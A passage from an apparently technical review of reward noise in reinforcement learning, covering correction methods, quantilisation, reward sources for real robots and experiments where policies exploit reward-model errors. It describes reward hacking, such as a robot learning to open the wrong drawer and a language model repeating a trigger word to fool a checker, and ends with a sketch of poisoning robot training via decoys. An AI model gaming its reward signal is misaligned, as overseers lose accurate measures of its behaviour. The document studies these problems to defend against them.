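It is not obvious why the correction should help here. The judge gave one verdict per attempt, so the agent could not collect false rewards by idling, and shifting and stretching the rewards by constants should leave the ranking of policies almost unchanged. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such changes make no difference in expectation, but note that the scale of the rewards can affect training stability. The gain may come from this effect on stability, or partly from chance, since they report only one success rate for each setup.

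The size of the labelled sample matters more when a judge checks repeatedly. With 400 labelled failures, an estimated FPR of 0.1 is accurate to about three percentage points either way. If the true FPR is 0.13 and the correction assumes 0.1, each step of hovering earns 0.03/0.7, or about 0.04. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot loses only 0.01 by waiting one step, so it gains by continuing to hover. Assuming an FPR slightly above the estimate would be safer, because hovering would then lose a little reward. But if the robot could also end the attempt by dropping the plug, that loss might encourage it to give up.

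The error rates can also change during training. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that as an agent improves, it reaches different screens, where the judge may make different errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker, used without reference answers, whose FPR was 0.32 on answers from a weak model but 0.83 on answers from a strong one. If the FNR were 0.1 for both, a correction based on the weak model's rates would give the strong model's wrong answers an average reward of 0.88.

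Developers have tried similar corrections on language models that learn mathematics. They have to apply the correction after GRPO calculates the advantages, because that calculation would otherwise cancel it. One version needs only the false negative rate, the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects. A developer can estimate this rate by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second, small verifier. When a verifier rejected correct answers because of their format, this version raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With ordinary verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points, and the correction failed if the reference answers were wrong, even with the true error rates.

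### When the error rate varies from place to place

A single pair of error rates is not enough if the judge is worse in some places than in others. Suppose the FPR is 0.1 almost everywhere, but glare raises it to 0.5 at one position beside the socket. With the surrogate rewards from before, a robot that always fails at that position earns

0.5 × 1.286 + 0.5 × (−0.143) = 0.57

on average. A robot that attempts the real task and succeeds half the time earns 0.5. The first robot never inserts a plug, yet it has the higher average reward, so training favours its policy.

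The uncorrected rewards also favour failing in the glare, by 0.50 to 0.45. The correction divides this difference by 0.7, which widens it from 0.05 to 0.07. More training data would only make the robot more likely to learn the wrong choice.

The formula would work if the engineer measured error rates separately at each position. But that requires labelled examples from every place the robot might go, including places it reaches only after it has learned to exploit the judge. A sample from early in training could easily contain no attempts in the glare.

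### Predicting the most common reward

The distributional reward critic, which Chen and colleagues introduced, can cope with some differences between places because it predicts the reward from the situation. It learns how often each reward occurs in a given situation and takes the most common one as the true reward. Unlike the majority vote of Wang and colleagues, it doesn't need many visits to exactly the same state, because a neural network can generalise between similar situations. It works as follows:

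1. The program divides the range of possible rewards into equal intervals, or bins.
2. A network receives the state, the action and the next state, and learns to predict the probability that the observed reward falls in each bin.
3. The program takes the bin with the highest probability to be the true one.
4. It shifts the observed reward by the number of bins between the observed bin and the predicted one, and the agent learns from the result.

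For example, suppose rewards run from 0 to 10 in ten bins. The true reward is 7.3, but an error lowers it by five bins to 2.3. If the network predicts the bin from 7 to 8, the program adds five bins and recovers 7.3. The recovery is exact because the noise in this test shifts rewards by whole bins. With ordinary sensor noise, the result could be off by part of a bin.

During training, the penalty for a wrong prediction is larger when the predicted bin is far from the observed one. Good rewards are rare at first, so with an ordinary penalty the network can keep its penalty low by always predicting the common, poor rewards. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the weighted penalty raised the average score from 852 to 2,127.

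A general version of the method also works out how many bins to use. It trains several networks, each with a different number of bins. Their prediction error rises with the number of bins until that number matches the number in the noise, and then levels off. The method chooses the number at which the error starts to level off.

The main comparison covered 48 settings, combining four simulated robot bodies, three numbers of bins and four noise levels. The distributional reward critic and its general version each came within 5% of the best score in 44 settings, compared with 11 for reward estimation, the best earlier method. On HalfCheetah with 16 bins and half the rewards wrong, the general version scored 2,496, the standard algorithm scored 834, and the surrogate reward scored 946 even with the true matrix. With clean rewards, the standard algorithm scored 2,621. The method adds about eight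 minutes to a 26-minute training run.

These results are impressive, but the noise suited the method because the true reward was by far the most common one in most settings. When 70% of rewards were wrong, the true bin still received 30%, and with 16 bins the errors were spread over 15 others. With six bins, the errors were spread unevenly over only five, so a wrong bin could receive more than 30%. In that setting, the version that knew the number of bins scored −3 on HalfCheetah, compared with 2,250 with 16 bins.

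A pass-or-fail task has only two bins, so the most common reward in a given situation is the true one only if the judge is right more than half the time there. If glare raises the false positive rate (FPR) at one position to 0.4, a well-trained critic still predicts 0 for a failure there, while the surrogate reward would average 0.43. At an FPR of 0.6, the critic predicts 1 and replaces even the judge's correct rejections with successes, which makes the reward worse than if it had been left uncorrected.

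Chance outcomes can also mislead the critic if the next state does not show what happened. Suppose one grip succeeds 90% of the time and another 70%, but the plug is hidden from the robot's own sensors. The judge passes 73% of attempts with the first grip and 59% with the second. The most common reward is 1 for both, so the critic would treat the two grips as equally good, while plain averaging would preserve the difference.

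### Checking a reward from elsewhere

Decoupled feedback lets the house robot check the shower's reward while the robot is somewhere else. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the robot asks a person in the kitchen about the reward.

They assume that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the information, not on which state the information is about. They also assume that information is corrupt in at most q states. The agent can then learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from either

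- at least one state that is known to be safe, or
- more than 2q different states.

The second condition works because at most q of the observations can be wrong. If there are at least 2q + 1, then at least q + 1 are right, and since the right ones all agree, they form the majority. With one faulty room, the robot needs information about the shower's reward from three rooms. If the information from the shower puts that reward at 1, but the information from the kitchen and the hall puts it at 0, the robot takes 0 as the true reward. With only the shower and the kitchen, there would be a tie.

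In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes each reward from only one state, so the second condition can hold only if q is zero. Everitt and colleagues prove that with decoupled feedback, the average regret per step of an agent that aims for true reward eventually reaches zero, but this may take a long time. For a grid of 25 squares and five actions, the bound in their proof is nearly 10¹⁷ steps. That bound is for an agent that wanders at random, so a robot that chose where to look would need far fewer steps.

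Everitt and colleagues compare three sources of this information. An agent can watch an expert, but the expert's actions reveal only the value of states that are easy to reach, and the agent may misread those actions in the corrupt state. Stories can describe any state and are available from many places. A person can also carefully evaluate situations from time to time, perhaps when the robot is back in the laboratory, which would then be the safe state.

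For a plug-inserting robot, the safe state could be a test bench where an engineer checks whether a sample of the finished boards works.

Combining several imperfect judges can also help if their errors are independent. A majority vote of three judges, each with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, has an FPR of about 0.03 and an FNR of about 0.10, which raises J from 0.7 to 0.87. But judges of the same kind tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models used as judges were together equivalent to only about two independent votes. Errors from cameras with different viewing angles may be more independent.

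Occasional checks may not be enough once an agent has found an error to exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiment with trigger words, using a perfect checker on every tenth training step was enough when the faulty checker had only made learning stall. When the fault caused accuracy to collapse, researchers had to use the perfect checker on every second step, and the model still kept producing the trigger word.

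### Choosing at random among good options

If no independent check is available, an agent can limit the damage by not always seeking the highest observed reward. Everitt and colleagues study this approach, called quantilisation, from a 2016 paper by Taylor. The agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. The idea is that a fault is likely to affect the state that looks best, but unlikely to affect most of the good ones.

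Suppose that at most q of N states are corrupt, and that high rewards are common enough for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states to reach δ. The guarantee follows in four steps:

1. Every state on the list has an observed reward of at least δ.
2. At most q of these rewards are false, and in the worst case the true reward in those states is 0.
3. If the list contains n states, the average true reward is therefore at least δ·(1 − q/n).
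4. Since n is at least (1 − δ)·N, the best guarantee comes from setting δ to 1 − √(q/N). The average true reward is then at least (1 − √(q/N))².

In the earlier example of 100 states with evenly spaced rewards, two of them corrupt, the agent that chose the apparent best state earned 0.01 per step. For a quantilising agent, the formula gives a δ of about 0.86, which leaves 15 states on the list. Only one of them is corrupt, so the agent earns 0.86 on average. It is guaranteed at least 0.74 wherever the corrupt states are.

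Like the worst-case defence against poisoned rewards, this protection lowers the agent's reward when no states are corrupt. The agent would then average 0.93 instead of the 1 it could earn by choosing the best state.

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation on the small grid where Q-learning had settled on the corrupt square. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps.

| Goal squares | Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
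|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.765 |

With four goals, the agent has a four in five chance of picking a real one, which is worth 0.9, so it should average about 0.72. The results were close to that. With one goal, it should pick the real one half the time and average 0.45, but it did worse, especially with a δ of 0.8, the value the formula recommends. The formula assumes that high rewards are common, but they were rare on this grid.

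Results vary widely between runs, which these averages don't show. An agent that picks a goal square does well from then on, while one that picks the corrupt square earns almost nothing. A fifth of the robots failing might be acceptable to someone who owns a hundred, but perhaps not to someone who owns only one. Making a new random choice every day would spread the risk over time.

Adding random actions does not have the same effect. Q-learning in this test already took a random action 10% of the time, but it returned to the corrupt square after each one. If most actions lead to a corrupt state, random actions will take the agent there more often.

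Quantilisation becomes much harder when a robot has to keep moving to earn reward. Choosing at random among good policies is not enough, because many of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that chooses among policies that earn their rewards in different states, but it would first have to evaluate every policy. The small grid, with five actions available in each of 25 squares, has 5²⁵ policies, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. Everitt and colleagues consider this version impractical and leave finding an approximation to future work.

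They speculate that quantilisation would help the boat that circled in a lagoon, because many ways of winning the race scored only about 20% less than circling. A plug-inserting robot might likewise have many good approaches to the socket and only one position with glare. But if a smeared lens made every jammed plug look seated, false successes could outnumber real ones, and a random choice would probably be bad.

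### Choosing a method

An engineer can combine some of these methods. On CartPole, for example, Wang and colleagues often got faster learning or better scores by averaging surrogate rewards, because the correction removed the bias and the averaging reduced the variance. But among remedies for language models, Gupta and Joshi found none that had been shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together, so the choice of method depends on which assumption the engineer can check.

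| Method | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reward estimation | Errors average to zero in each situation | Any bias remains |
| Surrogate reward with known error rates | The rates are the same everywhere, and J is not zero | Places with unusual error rates; a J near zero makes learning very slow |
| Surrogate reward with rates from a majority vote | In addition, each action in a given state always deserves the same reward, and the judge is usually right | Chance outcomes; errors that repeat on every visit |
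| Surrogate reward with rates from labelled examples | The sample is large enough, and the rates stay the same during training | The agent reaches situations that the sample did not cover |
| Distributional reward critic | The most common observed reward in each situation is the true one | Places where the judge is usually wrong; chance outcomes that the next state does not show |
| Decoupled feedback | Each reward is observable from a safe state, or from more than 2q states of which at most q are corrupt | The same fault affects every source of information |
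| Quantilisation | Good options greatly outnumber falsely rewarded ones | Few good options, or a widespread fault; tasks that require constant movement |

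## Does wider use of reinforcement learning make reward noise a central problem?

Papers on noisy rewards often appeal to real applications. Wang and colleagues, for example, give robot sensors and attackers as reasons for their work, although they ran their tests in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks. The argument that reward noise becomes a central problem as reinforcement learning spreads to real tasks has four premises:

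1. A simulator can compute the reward from the exact state of the task, but a real task needs a measurement or a judgement.
2. Judgement becomes less reliable as tasks become harder and more varied.
3. Training steers the agent towards errors in its favour, so the harm can be greater than the average error rate suggests.
4. The known remedies require knowledge that real tasks seldom provide.

### Where real robots get their rewards

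Recent systems offer a direct test of the first premise. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained two robot arms on eight tasks, from inserting a USB plug to folding a rag, using a success classifier to provide the reward. *PAKT* (2026) describes another such classifier, for which a user labelled images as successes by holding down a button whenever the task was in a finished state. All other images were labelled as failures.

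Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward model called VLAC, which compares two camera images and estimates how much closer the second is to the goal. It also decides when the task is done. In *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026), people scored attempts from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 to provide training data for reward models.

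The table adds these to systems from earlier sections.

| Source of reward | System | Task | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor rule | *Robot Trains Robot*, 2025 | Walking, swinging | Treadmill speed; force on a supporting arm |
| Sensor rule | *The Open Ant*, 2026 | Walking | Printed markers that an overhead webcam tracks |
| Classifier | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Eight handling tasks | Classifier that an operator corrects with a foot pedal |
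| Classifier | *PAKT*, 2026 | Insertion | Classifier with about 4,500 labelled images per task |
| Classifier | *EvoHIL*, 2026 | Pushing candy, putting away a box | Classifier that learns from an operator's confirmations |
| Reward model | Zhai and colleagues, 2025 | Four handling tasks | Estimated progress between two images |
| Reward model | *RoboReward*, 2026 | Moving a toy, opening a drawer | Score from 1 to 5 |
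| Reward model | Liang and colleagues, 2026 | Moving objects | Estimated progress; success above a probability of 0.6 |
| Reward model | *The Right Kind of Wrong*, 2026 | Five handling tasks | Model that learned from partial scores |
| Human label | *RL Token*, 2026 | Plugging in chargers and cables | Supervisor's verdict |
| Human label | *HiL-ResRL*, 2026 | Plug insertion and others | Operator's verdict |
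| Human label | *Event2Reward*, 2026 | Inserting plugs and memory modules | Operator's verdict, plus estimated progress |
| Human label | *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026 | Inserting, hanging, opening a drawer | Manual success labels |

Both sensor rules reward movement, which instruments measure well. All eleven systems that handle objects rely on a trained judge or a person. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives one reason: a program can compute the distance to an object from known positions, but judging cleanliness requires other evidence.

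The thirteen published systems are not a random sample, and factories may use unpublished sensor rules. Researchers also sometimes use a judged reward when they could measure success. Zhao and colleagues used a classifier for USB insertion, although Schoettler and colleagues had obtained an exact reward for a USB plug in 2019 by checking the electrical connection. A classifier is easier to reuse on the next seven tasks. With that qualification, the first premise holds for robots that handle objects.

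### Hard to do and hard to judge

The best evidence for the second premise concerns unfamiliar tasks. Zhai and colleagues tested VLAC on videos of experts doing tasks correctly, where its estimate of progress should rise from start to finish. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated progress and the images' true order, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

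| Video collection | In VLAC's training data? | Instruction only | With one example video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Yes | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| DROID | Yes | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| RT-1 | No | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Dobb-E | No | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| RH20T | No | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| EgoDex (human hands) | No | 0.05 | 0.44 |

Without an example video, VLAC barely distinguished the beginning of a task from the end on RH20T. Providing one video corrected much of this problem, so a laboratory that can record a single good demonstration can expect much better results. VLAC's rewards were also useful for training, raising success on four real tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts.

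These figures are weak evidence of how difficult a task is, because a task can be hard to do and easy to check, as with the live USB cable, or easy to do and hard to check. How much a failure looks like a success matters more. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *UniIntervene* that a memory module that has just missed its slot looks almost the same as a seated one. They counted an insertion as successful only if the module had latched, whereas Nie and colleagues accepted modules whose clips had not engaged. These are different definitions of success, and a more accurate camera would not settle which is right.

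The second premise is therefore true of variety and of tasks whose failures resemble successes, but it is unproven for difficulty in general.

### The wrong drawer

An experiment on a real arm now provides direct evidence for the third premise. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. The reward came from Robometer, Liang and colleagues' model. For comparison, they trained other copies using the simulator's exact record of whether the middle drawer had opened as the reward. They trained all the policies in simulation, then ran them on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

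| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Exact reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training with Robometer raised the robot's success rate but also made it nearly three times as likely to open the wrong drawer, a problem that an engineer tracking only the success rate would have missed.

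Robometer's overall accuracy also looked fine, but only because most failures were easy to tell from successes. Given one success and one failure at random from the initial policy's attempts in simulation, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involved a wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, close to chance. Wrong drawers made up only about 17% of the failures, so Robometer must have been right about 91% of the time on the rest (0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85).

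The robot doesn't have to look for the judge's mistakes for this to happen. If training penalises large departures from the initial policy, the best policy gives each attempt a new probability:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% achieve nothing. If the judge gives the first two groups 0.7 and the last 0.1, and β is 0.5, the shares become 33%, 27% and 40%. Successes and wrong drawers both grow at the expense of attempts that achieve nothing. An outcome becomes more common whenever it scores better than the outcomes it replaces, even if a real success would score just as well.

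Luo and colleagues applied this rule to a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. Before training, they predicted that Robometer's rewards would cause trouble in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

Two simulated tasks can't show how common the problem is, but a second reward model, RoboReward 8B, had the same effect on the drawer task, so the problem isn't specific to Robometer. The third premise is the best supported of the four, at least for judges that consistently make the same kind of mistake.

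### What an engineer can find out

Wang and colleagues concede that engineers often don't know the error rates that their correction method requires. Robot laboratories tend to improve the system that assigns rewards instead of correcting the rewards afterwards. Zhao and colleagues warn that a classifier with 95% precision in advance tests can still make many mistakes once the robot starts learning. In their system, a positive classification also ends the attempt, so one false positive is enough to record a failed attempt as a success. With a false positive rate of 1% per step and independent errors, a robot that hasn't succeeded has a 63% chance of triggering a false success within 100 steps. That false success earns a reward of 10, equal to the total penalty for 200 ordinary steps at 0.05 each. Their operator therefore corrects wrong classifications with a foot pedal, and the classifier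 trains again on the corrected labels.

*PAKT* addresses the same problem before training starts by including failures that look like successes, such as a memory module touching the wrong slot. For the drawer task, Luo and colleagues found a fix that redraws the images of each attempt with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, so that opening the upper drawer no longer looks like progress. This needs no labels, but redrawing the scene requires a simulator. On the real arm, the rate of opening the wrong drawer then stayed at 10.8%, and the robot opened the right one in 18.3% of trials.

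The knowledge is therefore available in a laboratory, for one task at a time, while someone is watching or a simulator is running. The fourth premise is too strong for that setting, but much more plausible for a robot that keeps learning in a customer's kitchen.

### Training in simulation

The most obvious objection is that a robot can learn in a simulator, where the reward is exact, and then move to the real world. The drawer experiment shows that this can work. Policies trained with the exact reward did better on the real arm than the initial policy, even though the arm never received a reward. However, their success rate at opening the right drawer fell from about 31% in simulation to 20% on the real arm.

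The method depends on having a good simulator, and *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) argues that one rarely exists. Some systems, such as soft objects and cooling plants for data centres, are too complex to model well. Others, such as an arm that has to assemble whatever arrives, vary too much for modelling each case to be practical. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that even an accurate simulator doesn't remove the need to adapt to a new robot hand or task on the real machine. The paper proposes a method for training on real robots, which gave its authors some interest in making this claim, but the drop from 31% to 20% is consistent with it.

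Simulation doesn't guarantee an accurate reward either. The robot that opened the wrong drawer had learned to do so in a simulator. Someone still has to write a rule for success, and if a reward model replaces that rule, the policy learns the model's errors and keeps them outside the simulator.

Simulation can also help indirectly, by giving a reward model more failures to learn from with little effort. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, people scored the real attempts, but a program scored the simulated ones based on which stages of the task the robot had reached.

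### Leaving the verdict to people

People can also judge the outcome, as they did in four of the thirteen systems. This takes little effort for short tasks. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, an arm trained with manual success labels learned in eight minutes to insert a USB plug, then succeeded in all 50 test attempts.

Having people judge every attempt gets expensive with many robots. If a thousand robots each make one attempt a minute, and a person needs five seconds to judge each attempt, about 83 people would have to work without a break to keep up. They would also make mistakes, more often towards the end of a shift.

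As training becomes more automated, people may be needed mainly to judge the robot's performance. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of rescuing a robot that gets stuck during training. A person controlled the robot for 54% of the steps with HIL-SERL, but only 0.77% with the paper's own method, which mostly uses automatic corrections. *One Demonstration Is Enough* also replaced the human rescuer, citing operators' fatigue and cost, but a person still supplied the rewards.

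### When noise helps

Wang and colleagues found that agents sometimes scored higher when trained on corrected noisy rewards than on true rewards. This surprised them, and they conjecture that the noise and the correction together increase exploration. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the distributional reward critic, also report cases in which mild noise helped.

False rewards could help a robot find a better action. Suppose a robot always uses the grip with the higher estimated reward, and early bad luck has left the better grip's estimate at 0.4 and the worse grip's at 0.5. If the worse grip always earned 0.5, the robot would never try the better one. With a learning rate of 0.1, three false rewards of 0 in a row would lower the worse grip's estimate to 0.36, so the robot would switch and perhaps discover that the other grip is better.

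But a designer can get the same benefit without altering the rewards by making the robot occasionally try a random grip. The explanation also applies only to errors that vary. Robometer's bias toward the upper drawer was consistent, so it gave the robot no reason to explore anything else. These results suggest that designers can tolerate a little random noise, but they give little reason to want it.

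### The nine challenges

Other obstacles may matter more than reward noise. In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed nine challenges that keep reinforcement learning out of real use, and in 2020 they published a revised list with experiments. The table follows the order of the 2020 list.

| Challenge | Connection with the reward |
|---|---|
| 1. Learning from limited samples | Indirect: noise increases the number of attempts needed |
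| 2. Delays in actuators, sensors or rewards | Direct |
| 3. Many possible states and actions | None |
| 4. Limits that the system must not violate | None |
| 5. Partly hidden or changing conditions | Indirect: sensor noise belongs here, as an error in what the agent observes |
| 6. Conflicting or poorly specified goals in the reward | Direct |
| 7. Choosing actions quickly | None |
| 8. Learning from stored records | Indirect: the records may contain wrong rewards |
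| 9. Policies that operators can understand | None |

Only two of the nine directly concern the reward, and neither is about errors in measuring a well-chosen reward. The sixth comes closest, but its example is an operator who wants a robot arm to be accurate, fast, economical and gentle on its joints at once, which is a problem of deciding what to reward.

A shortage of samples is less of a barrier for short handling tasks than it once was. The 2020 experiments ran for 30,000 episodes each, while VLAC's robots needed 200 attempts, though they first learned from about 100 demonstrations. Trained judges have also become a common source of reward, and they introduce a kind of error that isn't on the list.

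Obstacles other than reward noise still matter in recent experiments. In UniIntervene++, every method used the same task rewards, but a robot without help never learned to transfer a ring or fold a towel because it almost never succeeded by chance. With adaptive help, its success rates reached 88% on the ring task and 85% on the towel task.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) address a different problem in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. When a robot makes a mistake and a person rescues the attempt, the reward for success is correct, but the algorithm also credits the mistake. They used a small model to detect where progress reversed before the rescue, and lowered the value of those actions. Average success on five real tasks rose from 58.0% to 82.5%.

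These gains are of the same order as those from a better judge. In the RoboReward experiments, success on one task rose from 10% to 75% when a person gave the rewards instead of a general-purpose model. None of these studies varied both the judge and the learning method, so they can't show which matters more.

The obstacles also make each other worse. False rewards can outnumber real ones when successes are rare, so any method that makes success more common also makes the rewards more reliable.

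For accidental errors, the case for treating reward noise as a central problem is strongest for robots that handle varied objects, learn on real hardware and have nobody checking their reward signals. Few published systems work like that yet, though many are moving in that direction. Other problems matter more than reward noise for a walking robot with a tracking camera, or an arm that learns one insertion task under supervision.

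### The case for attacks

These findings do not show that attackers will corrupt robots' rewards. The evidence on accidental reward errors comes largely from real robots, but the reward-poisoning experiments took place in simulation, and no one is known to have poisoned a physical robot's reward.

Wider use does give attackers more to aim at. Every downloaded reward model and every outside contractor who labels attempts is another way in.

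The drawer and cube experiments suggest a way to manipulate a robot's training without access to its software. Whether training went wrong on the stacking task depended on where the cubes were and which decoy was present. Someone who could arrange the objects around a robot might therefore be able to choose what it learned by leaving the right decoy in view. They would need to know something about how the robot tends to behave and which errors its judge misses, and so far nobody has tried this.
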